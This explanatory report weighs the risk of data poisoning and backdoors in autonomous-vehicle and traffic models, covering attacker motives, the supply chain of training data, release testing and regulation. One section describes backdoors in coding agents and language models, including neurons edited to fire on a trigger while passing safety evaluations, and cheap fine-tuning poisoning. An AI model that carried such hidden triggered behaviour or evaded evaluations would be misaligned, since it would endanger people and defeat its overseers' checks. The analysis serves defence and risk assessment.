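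This is close to what newspapers warned of with VillainNet, the backdoor hidden in one part of an adaptable network. Faro de Vigo's *Vehículos autónomos* (2026) listed stolen routes and altered destinations among the backdoor's dangers. Sun and colleagues came much closer to redirecting a car than the VillainNet experiments did, and they did so without corrupting any training. However, their attacker needs the victim's model or a similar one to design the patterns, and has to drive in full view of the victim's cameras.

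### False traffic reports

Navigation services provide the clearest record of people manipulating transport data for their own benefit. Android Authority's *Residents put up fake reports on Waze to divert traffic* (December 2014) described people in Los Angeles County who logged fake accidents because the app Waze was sending drivers from a busy freeway through their streets.

Timothy Connor, a water engineer in Takoma Park, Maryland, copied the tactic when Waze and other apps began showing drivers a shortcut down his street to avoid a road repair. The apps helped bring several hundred extra cars an hour past his house. According to the Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again*, he posted false wrecks and speed traps every rush hour for two weeks, until Waze removed him. He said the reports "didn't do much". In other places, neighbours filed matching reports to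 make them more credible. Waze said it can tell when a phone isn't moving, and that the next drivers along the road soon contradict a fake accident.

*Waze Data Poisoning* (Schneier on Security, 2016) calls false reports to Waze "data poisoning", the name of a training-time attack, but they are false data injection unless a model later learns from them.

Two demonstrations fooled navigation apps by imitating traffic. According to Sophos News (2016), Israeli students wrote a program in 2014 that impersonated phones, registered thousands of fake Waze users and gave them false positions, which made Waze show a traffic jam that did not exist. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 phones through Berlin in a small wagon, and MyNorthwest reported that they fooled Google Maps within minutes. Weckert did not have to falsify any positions, because the phones really were moving slowly.

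Anyone who files false traffic reports can watch the result on a phone and adjust the attack at once. Someone who poisons a forecasting model has to wait for the next training run and may never learn whether it worked. Poisoning could offer a resident like Connor only persistence, since a model that had learned to expect delays on his street might keep drivers away after he stopped reporting. But his reports would have to outweigh all the honest data from the same street, and Waze removed him after two weeks.

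### What a backdoor offers in return

The remaining alternative is conventional hacking, which can let a criminal steal a transport company's data or demand a ransom without knowing anything about machine learning. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that ordinary security problems, such as access control and stolen computing power, were a larger concern than attacks on the models themselves. Someone who has already broken in might still plant a backdoor in a model, because it could survive after the company has removed the intruder and repaired its software.

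The table compares the methods. The entries on tracing and payoff are mostly judgements, because few of these attacks have a record outside experiments.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Wait for a result | Reliability | Targets and payoff | How investigators might trace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite signals | A transmitter near the vehicle | Minutes | Other sensors can expose it | Vehicles in range; diversion or delay | By locating the transmitter |
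| Altered or printed sign | A place in the camera's view | Seconds | Varies with the model, angle and light | Vehicles passing one spot; a crash or delay | From camera footage, if someone removes the sign |
| Screen on a lead car | A car in front, and the victim's model or a similar one | Minutes | 34 of 39 simulated routes | One chosen vehicle; robbery or abduction | From the victim's own cameras |
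| False traffic reports | Phones or fake accounts | Minutes | Good until other drivers contradict them | Drivers using the app; a quieter street | Through the accounts |
| Conventional hacking | A software flaw or stolen password | Hours to months | Depends on the flaw | One car or a whole company; data or ransom | Through access logs |
| Backdoor | Influence over training and, usually, a trigger on the road | Weeks to years | Unknown for vehicles in service | Possibly every car with the model; a chosen error | Through stored training data, if anyone suspects it |

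A backdoor lets the attacker choose the exact error and make the trigger look ordinary, whereas an evasion attack has to exploit whatever weakness the model already has. The same backdoor may be present in every vehicle that runs the model. The poisoning may also happen months before the harm, which makes the two hard to connect. However, the attacker has to wait and can't be sure the backdoor will work, since they usually cannot test the victim's finished model before it is on the road.

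### An illustrative calculation

Whether those gains are worth the effort depends on the attacker. The risk-scoring method in *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) therefore has a system's owner first select a type of attacker, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. It then scores each attack by how feasible it is for that attacker, how often it has succeeded in published experiments and how much harm it would do. For poisoning in transport, the published success rates would come from very few experiments.

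A simpler calculation shows why the type of attacker matters so much:

Expected gain = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · B − C − q · F

Here p₁ is the chance that the poisoned data enters the training set, p₂ that it survives curation (the developer's checking and filtering), p₃ that the backdoor survives any retraining, and p₄ that the trigger works when the attacker uses it. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. B is the payoff, C is the cost of the attack, q is the chance of getting caught, and F is the loss if caught.

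All the figures in the table are invented, and the payoff is $100,000. The outsider plants altered pictures where a developer might collect them, and the contractor labels the developer's data.

| Attacker (all figures invented) | Enters | Survives curation | Survives retraining | Trigger or sign works | Overall chance | Chance × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a backdoor | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 1.5% | $1,500 |
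| Contractor with a backdoor | 90% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 13.5% | $13,500 |
| Anyone with an altered sign | – | – | – | 30% | 30% | $30,000 |

If costs and risks were equal, the outsider's backdoor would need a payoff 20 times that of the sign to be as attractive, and the contractor's would need one about 2.2 times as large. The risk of getting caught can also change the decision. If the contractor has a 10% chance of exposure and would lose the equivalent of $150,000, the expected penalty is $15,000, which eliminates the gain.

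Repeated attempts raise the sign's chance of success more than the backdoor's. If three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one sign works is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The contractor can also try the trigger three times, but this helps only if the backdoor is in the model, and the chance of that is 27%. The overall chance of success rises to 0.27 × (1 − 0.5³), or 24%, and further attempts cannot raise it above 27%.

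A backdoor serves an attacker better than tampering with a road sign if the attacker wants something that tampering can't achieve, such as the same failure in many cities on the same day, or values secrecy more than speed. This calculation leaves out the skill each attack requires, which may matter to the attacker as much as money.

### Who might still prefer a backdoor

Insiders are the most plausible poisoners because they may already have access and some have a grievance. One respondent to the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues reported that a partner company's labelling staff felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. The staff needed no technical knowledge to do this. They were not planting a backdoor, though, and the respondent did not say that the models were for transport.

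A lawsuit in China involved a similar motive. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused a former doctoral intern of tampering with code in a model-training project in June and July 2024. According to TechNode (2024), the company attributed this to his dissatisfaction with how it shared out resources and said its official projects were unaffected. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) described the alleged target as infrastructure for training a large language model. If the allegation is true, he disrupted training rather than trying to hide a behaviour in a finished product.

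Other insiders have had more to gain from theft. In January 2026, a US jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing more than 2,000 pages of secrets about the company's AI hardware and software. According to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), prosecutors said that he had founded his own AI company in China. A competitor can use stolen designs immediately, whereas a backdoor in Google's models would have done little for his company. Convictions are a biased sample, however, because copying files may be easier to detect and prove than altering a few training examples.

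A competitor could also profit from a rival's public failure. One serious crash can damage confidence in a robotaxi service, and a hidden trigger would let the competitor choose when it happened. But a carmaker that ordered such an attack would risk criminal charges and its own survival, and the crash could also damage confidence in its automated cars.

A supplier of models or labelled data has excellent access but would have a lot to lose from an attack, since the customer knows who delivered the product. The more likely attacker is a single employee, or an intruder using the supplier to reach its customers. By compromising one supplier, an attacker might reach several carmakers at once, which would increase the gain without much extra work.

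An insurance fraudster could use a backdoor to cause crashes like those triggered in the traffic-smoothing experiment, then claim the insurance money. Fraudsters can already cause crashes by braking sharply in front of human drivers, so a backdoor would be useful only if automated cars became common and too good at avoiding such collisions. Repeating the fraud would also leave recordings of the same odd manoeuvre before every claim.

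States have the strongest reason to accept a long wait between planting a manipulation and using it. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for an Israeli security institute, argues that an adversary could plant a dormant manipulation in peacetime and activate it in a crisis. He lists states and their allies among the possible attackers, along with criminals, competitors, insiders and people with few resources. He argues that the last group may only need to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it.

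That reduces the resources an attempt takes, but its success is still uncertain. A state planning for a crisis needs the backdoor to work on a date it doesn't yet know, in a model that the developer may have replaced several times by then. It would have to either poison each new version or rely on data that the developer keeps reusing. A state can also spoof satellite signals over a large area whenever it chooses. A backdoor is therefore more plausible as one of several prepared options than as the only one.

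### Would anyone release a poisoned model?

Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners why poisoning might be irrelevant. The most common reason, given in 14 replies, was that outsiders had no access to the data. In eight replies, practitioners doubted that anyone would be motivated enough to try.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues give another reason to doubt that an attacker would gain much from availability poisoning. It makes a model noticeably worse, so the developer is unlikely to put the model into production. The argument assumes that the developer tests each new model on trustworthy data, that the damage shows up in the test, and that an older model can stay in service in the meantime.

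A model with a backdoor can pass a test of its normal performance, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider backdoors easy to overlook. The experiments on road signs and lanes support this view. However, some lidar and trajectory backdoors reduced normal performance enough for a careful developer to investigate, so testing still offers some protection against poorly designed backdoors.

An attacker can gain from availability poisoning in two situations, even if testing would expose the damage. The first is when an operator refits a traffic forecaster every night and puts it into service without testing it. The second is when the attacker wants the developer to fail. If a resentful employee spoils a training run, the company loses weeks of work and computing time whether or not it releases the model.

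### The incident record

In 2024, Fernández Llorca and colleagues knew of no poisoning incident involving automated vehicles, either from the media or earlier research. As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe a confirmed incident in any part of transport.

Poisoning does happen outside transport. PromptRiskDB, a website that mirrors case studies from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, lists the 2020 poisoning of VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, as a real incident. It classes a better-known case as an exercise, in which researchers showed that an attacker could buy enough expired web domains to poison ten popular datasets. None of Hershkovitz's four leading cases involves transport. They are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, the Wikipedia and LAION datasets, a Russian-linked propaganda network, and a research study on dosing the drug warfarin.

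Surveys turn up slightly more cases than media reports do. Of the 139 practitioners in the 2022 survey, 17.3% had seen someone circumvent one of their AI systems, but only five described an attack specific to machine learning. Two of the five described poisoning. Another two described image-recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but they doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

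The public databases are large but poorly suited to finding poisoning. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which collects harms of every kind, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) compare nine collections in a table updated in July 2026 and find that most rely on media articles, not on reports from the affected organisations. They know of no established procedure for reporting AI security incidents. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with new ones but had only 32 incidents, and the published accounts lacked the detail needed for a thorough study of the attackers' motives.

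Bieringer and colleagues count something as an AI security incident only if it leads to harm, such as an injury or damage to property. Under this definition, a backdoor that nobody has triggered would count as a vulnerability rather than an incident, even if a carmaker found it in thousands of cars.

### How much the silence proves

The public would learn of a successful attack only if investigators looked beyond the immediate cause of a crash and distinguished a planted error from an ordinary one, and someone then published the finding. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that police work often ends with a report on the scene, the damage and any traffic offences. Going further may require the manufacturer's help and special software to read the vehicle's data, and many investigators have no training in automated systems.

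Poisoning is hard to tell from a bug, even for people who know the model. In one reply to the 2022 survey, too many samples from one malware family had made a malware detector perform worse than its previous version. It looked like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter. The opposite mistake, treating an attack as a bug, seems at least as easy to make.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a crash caused by a backdoor gets a detailed investigation half the time, that half of these investigations trace it to the model, that one in five of those recognises an attack, and that half of the findings become public. The chance that the public hears of any one attack is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2.5%. If d is that chance and n is the number of successful attacks, the chance of hearing about none of them is

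P(silence) = (1 − d)ⁿ

If each attack has a 2.5% chance of becoming known (d = 2.5%), there is a 78% chance that ten attacks would all stay unknown, and it would take 119 attacks to bring the chance that none becomes known below 5%. If d were 50%, five attacks would be enough. A lack of known attacks is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks only if each one is fairly likely to come to light.

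The formula treats the attacks as unconnected, so it probably overstates how easily they could stay hidden. Ten cars that swerved beside the same unusual object would attract more attention than ten unrelated crashes, particularly in a robotaxi fleet whose operator records every journey. EU rules on automated vehicles also provide for manufacturers to monitor and report safety problems in service, which could reveal such a pattern before anyone suspected an attack.

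The lack of reported attacks is also stronger evidence against attacks by some groups than by others. Terrorists want publicity and extortionists have to tell their victims, so a successful attack by either would be more likely to become known. An insurance fraudster would try to make each crash look ordinary. A state that had planted a backdoor for use in a future crisis would not yet have caused a crash to investigate.

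## Who can reach the training data of deployed systems, and what checks stand in the way

To plant a backdoor in a car or a traffic model, an attacker has to poison the training data or tamper with the model itself. Waymo, Tesla and Google have published accounts of how they train their systems, but these describe the steps from recording to release in more detail than the safeguards. Judgments about who could interfere and who would notice therefore rest partly on inference.

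### From a car's recordings to a software update

The table follows the steps in Waymo's accounts, most of which Tesla's driver-assistance system seems to share. The second and third columns are judgements.

| Step | Who could interfere | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet cars record the road | Anyone who stages a scene in front of them | Staff who view the clip |
| Software and staff select clips | Engineers who set the selection rules | Records of changes to the rules |
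| Software or people label the clips | Annotators, or whoever maintains the labelling software | A second, independent label |
| Engineers add pretrained models and simulated scenes | The supplier's staff, or people who planted material in its training data | Comparison with the supplier's original file, if someone altered it later |
| Engineers train the model | Employees, or intruders with stolen passwords | Access logs |
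| The company tests the model | Staff who choose the tests | An independent safety review |
| The company sends the update to its cars | Intruders who can sign software | The car's check of the signature |

Outsiders have the easiest access at the first step, but they control only what the camera sees, and the company may never use the clip. Tesla's dossier describes training clips that include rare and critical situations, and a preference for such clips could help an attacker. Parsons and Li used 16 poisoned scenes in their lidar attack. If a developer kept one in 10,000 ordinary clips but one in 20 near misses, getting 16 scenes into the training set would take, on average, 160,000 staged ordinary encounters or 320 staged near misses. Even 320 would be hard to hide, because the same odd object would keep appearing in front of the company's cars. Sixteen scenes might also be far too few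 for a commercial training set, which would be much larger than the one Parsons and Li poisoned.

Annotators, unlike passers-by, can change the labels a model learns from. Having a second person label each image is a strong check on them. If 2% of annotators are corrupt and each image goes to one annotator at random, corrupt annotators handle 20,000 of every million images. If each image goes to two, only about 400 would have two corrupt annotators. The company would also notice that the same people were involved in many disagreements, unless they falsified only the few images that contained the trigger. A second label doesn't help against attacks that leave the labels correct, or against the image-resizing attack on lane detection.

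One person who tampered with Waymo's automatic labelling software could change labels across the whole collection. Checking a random sample by hand would reveal a general fault, but probably not one that affects only images with a rare trigger.

The signature on an update lets a car confirm that the file came from the company and that nobody changed it on the way. It does not protect against a backdoor that was in the model before the company signed it.

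### A traffic service that learns from the public

Google Maps predicts traffic by combining live speeds from phones with historical patterns, information from local governments and reports from users, according to a 2020 Google blog post. Anyone with a phone can therefore contribute data. Google's engineers and cloud administrators could alter the stored history or the model, as their counterparts at a carmaker could.

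When the pandemic changed traffic in 2020, Google adjusted its models to give more weight to patterns from the previous two to four weeks than to older ones. This helps the models adapt, but it also gives a short attack more influence. A week of false reports makes up a quarter of a four-week history but only about 2% of a one-year history.

The number of honest users matters even more. If traffic on a street moves at 40 km/h and an attacker adds three phones that report 5 km/h, the average falls to 39.7 km/h with 300 honest phones and to 28.3 km/h with six. The median would stay at 40 km/h in both cases, so the effect of the false reports depends heavily on how the service combines them with the others, which Google does not explain in its post.

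Every completed trip also tests the forecast, because the service can compare the predicted travel time with the actual one. A carmaker has no such automatic check on most of its labels. The travel-time check is weaker if drivers avoid a street because of a false delay, since their trips would have exposed the error, and a quiet street may have few other drivers.

### How closed the data really is

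Nobody has reported a poisoning attack on a deployed transport model. For a robotaxi planner that learns from the company's own logs, this could be because data that a company collects inside its own systems is harder to poison. That doesn't explain the lack of reported attacks on navigation services, because their data comes from the public. There is no confirmed case of false reports to these services corrupting a trained model, so either few people attempt it, it rarely works, or nobody notices.

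Outside firms also label some driving data, which gives people outside the carmaker access to it. Scale, for example, annotated nuScenes, the public dataset used in several of the experiments on prediction and planning. An annotation firm may employ many people whom the carmaker never meets.

Public datasets are a less direct route into commercial cars than their popularity in research suggests. The standard licences for nuScenes and KITTI do not allow commercial use, so a carmaker that follows them would need separate permission to train a product on the data. Poisoning could still reach commercial cars indirectly if researchers released a model trained on a poisoned dataset and a carmaker used that model.

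Pretrained models, such as the Google models that Waymo builds on, leave a bigger gap in the checks on training data. A carmaker that guards all its own recordings may still know little about the data used to train someone else's model.

Open-weight driving models, whose parameters anyone can download, have made this route more important in 2026. In January, NVIDIA (2026) released Alpamayo 1, a 10-billion-parameter model that turns video into a planned path and a written explanation of the choice. NVIDIA offers it as a "teacher" rather than as software to run in a car. Developers can fine-tune it, use it to label data, or distil it by training a smaller model to imitate it.

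Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*. On 4 August 2026, NVIDIA opened it to commercial use under a licence that lets carmakers and suppliers fine-tune it and deploy derived models, according to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*. In its January announcement, NVIDIA named JLR, Lucid and Uber among the companies that Alpamayo could help, but this does not show that any of their vehicles on the road runs a model derived from Alpamayo.

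There is no sign that anyone has tampered with Alpamayo. An attacker would have to get into NVIDIA's own training process or persuade developers to download an altered copy. Developers could detect an altered copy by comparing the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, with the one NVIDIA publishes, but this would not reveal a problem already in the original.

A backdoor in a teacher might not reach the car at all. In distillation, the smaller model's parameters are

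θ_S = the θ that minimises Σ d(f_θ(x), f_T(x)), summed over the scenes x in D

Here D is the developer's collection of scenes, f_T(x) is the teacher's output for a scene, f_θ(x) is the smaller model's, and d measures the difference between them. The backdoor affects this sum only if D includes scenes with the trigger. A rare arrangement of traffic cones may not appear in D, and then the smaller model would probably not learn the backdoor. A balloon is more likely to appear. If one scene in 50,000 contains the trigger and D has 10 million scenes, the teacher gives up to 200 corrupted answers, or 0.002% of the total. That is about a quarter of the poisoning rate that was enough for the 2017 backdoor in face recognition, and nobody seems to have tested whether it would be enough for the smaller model to learn the backdoor.

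The same thing can happen when the teacher labels data. Verdict reports that Alpamayo 2 Super can cut labelling from months to days, and that NVIDIA also supplies software that labels raw driving data without human annotators. Carmakers that use it would depend less on contractors, but fewer people would look at the images.

### What attacks on coding agents suggest

Companies that build coding agents, which write and run software, use outside data and models in a similar way. *Trained to betray*, published by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft on 12 November 2026, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make such an agent run an attacker's code.

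A day earlier, Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) described another Microsoft project, called Lazarus. The researchers changed fewer than ten rarely used neurons in a model so that those neurons would detect a trigger and force the model to output a command. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. The altered model passed normal safety evaluations. Lazarus edits a finished model without retraining it, so it is not strictly data poisoning, but it leaves the same kind of hidden behaviour. Microsoft has not seen anyone use it in a real attack.

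Planting a backdoor by fine-tuning can also be cheap. In July 2026, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear made an open-weight model write code with a serious security flaw by training it on ten poisoned examples. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, this took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

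A carmaker that downloads a model checkpoint has to trust everyone who could have changed it, including anyone with access to the carmaker's own storage. Microsoft points out that a compromised account or development system is enough to expose even a model that a company built itself.

A real attack that month compromised this kind of account. On 17 November, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents, which has about 190,000 downloads a month. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the code ran whenever Python started, even if the toolkit wasn't in use. It copied passwords and access keys for cloud services and for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Security companies caught it, and the package index quarantined both versions. The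 aim was to steal credentials, and the report doesn't mention altered models, but a thief with the right key could replace a dataset or a checkpoint. Car companies' engineers use many of the same public packages.

Backdoors in coding agents are a less reliable guide to the consequences in driving models. A coding agent can run a command with whatever permissions it has, whereas a driving model usually outputs a path, which other software in the car may reject. A date trigger works only if the driving model receives the date. A trigger that a camera must detect also has to work in rain, at a distance and from changing angles, unlike a word in a text file.

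Some of the defences transfer only in part. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the original it came from:

Δ = W_checkpoint − W_original

A developer who has a trustworthy original of Alpamayo can check a fine-tuned copy for implanted neurons by subtracting the original's weights from the copy's. Benign fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while implanted neurons show up as large changes in a few places. This check doesn't work for a smaller model distilled from Alpamayo, because the two models' weights have different shapes and can't be subtracted. It also doesn't help if the original already contained the backdoor.

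Microsoft also suggests using AI agents to look for suspicious changes in the weights. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He added that catching experimental changes does not prove an agent would catch an attacker who had designed changes to evade it.

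An earlier Microsoft scanner looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Backdoored language models tend to memorise the poisoned text, so the scanner extracts that text and searches it for likely triggers. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A scanner for driving models would have to search for objects and manoeuvres instead of phrases, and the model's output would be a slightly different path each time.

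### Why release tests catch one attack and miss the other

Availability poisoning causes errors on ordinary inputs, which are what release tests use. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 4% of cases and the company tests it on 100,000 scenes. The company should see about 4,000 errors, and chance typically moves that number by √(100,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 62. If poisoning raises the error rate to 4.5%, the company should see about 500 extra errors, eight times the typical variation.

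A backdoor causes extra errors only when the trigger is present. If a fraction f of ordinary scenes contains the trigger, the chance that a test of n scenes includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is one in 10 million, the chance that the same 100,000 scenes include the trigger is 1%. The company would need about 30 million scenes to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, the resulting error might be one among more than a million. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the same basic reason why poisoned language models are hard to detect: they behave normally under almost all conditions. It also cites experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

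Availability poisoning can also go undetected in a test if the attacker raises the error rate slowly. In the example, a rise of 0.05 percentage points per release adds 50 errors, which is less than the typical variation. If the company compares each model only with the previous one, ten such releases bring the error rate to 4.5% without triggering an alarm. Comparing each release with a fixed older model would reveal the total rise.

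Official tests can also miss backdoors. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could tune a system to recognise the standard dummies on a test track without making it equally good at recognising real pedestrians in varied clothing. Newer European rules set requirements across a range of conditions instead of a few fixed tests, and let authorities retest production vehicles. These changes make it harder to tune a system to the test, but a retest without the trigger would still miss a backdoor.

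More useful checks trace where the model came from or limit what it can do. A company can keep a record of every clip, label and checkpoint, train a second model without one supplier's data and compare the two, or add unusual objects to test scenes. Comparing the models is most promising against an attack through a single supplier, though the test scenes still have to include the trigger. Waymo's onboard check of each planned path could reject a dangerous output even if nobody discovered the backdoor. That check helps less if it relies on the same corrupted perception, because a path through a pedestrian the system failed to detect would look safe.

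### What practitioners fear and what they have met

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations. Asked which attack on machine learning would hurt the most, the interviewees chose data poisoning more often than any other. Staff at 25 of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems.

Despite that worry, only two of the 139 practitioners in a later survey, by Grosse and colleagues in 2022, described a poisoning attack. A lack of tools similar to that reported in 2020 could help explain the low figure, since a company that can't detect poisoning won't report it.

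Neither study is about transport, and no published survey seems to ask carmakers or their suppliers how they check training data.

### What the rules require

Several laws and standards would require or encourage a carmaker to consider poisoning, but few mention it. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Rule or standard | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | In force since January 2021; applies to all new cars in the EU since July 2024 | Management of cybersecurity risks, including suppliers |
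| ISO/SAE 21434 | Industry standard, published 2021 | Cybersecurity in vehicle design, production and maintenance |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Industry specification, published 2024 | Safety of AI in vehicles, including its datasets |
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Safety of automated driving systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028, but only indirectly for vehicles | Security of high-risk AI, with poisoning named |
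| US connected-vehicle rule | Software limits start with model year 2027 | Links between vehicle software and China or Russia |

UN Regulation 155 lists threats that manufacturers must consider, including abuse of access by staff, attacks on the servers that support vehicles, and manipulation of software before an update. It does not specifically mention training data. A poisoned model could count as manipulated software, but only if an authority read the rule that way. ISO/SAE 21434 gives engineers a method for analysing threats and dividing security work between a carmaker and its suppliers, but it also leaves them to identify training data as something to protect.

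ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to specify, check and maintain datasets. It mainly addresses models that are unsafe because of errors or gaps, rather than attacks. Some of the same checks would still help against poisoning, because they can catch false labels whether they were added by mistake or on purpose.

The new UN rules on automated driving are further from taking effect than some headlines implied. A UN forum voted for them in June 2026, but under the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted only after six months, and only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object. A UN official expected it to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States and China are not part of the agreement that covers this regulation. They voted for matching rules under another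 agreement, which does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals.

The main duties under the UN rules are an audited safety management system covering the automated driving system's whole life, credible tests, on-road monitoring and a recorder for safety data (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the rules rely more on this management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An auditor could therefore ask how a company protects its training data. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules start at Level 3 automation, so they exclude driver assistance that needs constant supervision, such as Tesla's.

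Auditors may not know what to look for when they check how manufacturers develop AI. The proposal that led to a UN working group on AI in vehicles stated that approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for such audits, according to *AI* by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The group's draft guidance of May 2026 names data poisoning as a risk and gives examples of how to manage it, according to the same site. The United Kingdom had proposed adding poor management of AI supply chains as a risk.

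Some governments want to go further. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany and Japan proposed recommended requirements for datasets in May. In October, the Netherlands suggested that manufacturers run an "AI management system" covering data, model development and changes. GlobalAutoRegs describes this as a way to avoid approving every model update again. Auditing the process would then matter more, because an authority might not examine the retrained model itself. Another document from these discussions, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, states that safety systems do not learn while in use, and that retraining creates a new version which the manufacturer must validate again.

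The EU AI Act has the most explicit wording on data poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to tampering with pretrained components. The article does not apply directly to motor vehicles, but the Act requires the European Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

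Someone still has to decide which parts of a car the requirements cover. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that EU rules on machinery treat a safety component as something the product can work without, such as an emergency stop. A self-driving car cannot work without perception or planning, so they argue this definition may not suit it.

Article 15 may apply more directly to roads than to cars, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of road traffic. A learned signal controller could qualify, but a navigation app probably would not. In June 2026, the EU postponed the rules for uses on this list to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside products to 2 August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Systems already on the market by then need not comply unless their makers change them significantly (Soares,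 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*), although those meant for public authorities have a deadline in 2030. City traffic signals would often belong to this last group.

The US rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, bans the sale of passenger vehicles whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from companies with sufficient ties to China or Russia. This could keep out a supplier that a hostile state might pressure into planting a backdoor, but it would not stop a disgruntled American contractor from planting one. The rule concerns who developed the software and does not require anyone to inspect the training data. It also exempts open-source software, which it defines by access to human-readable source code. That definition is hard to apply to a model whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers.
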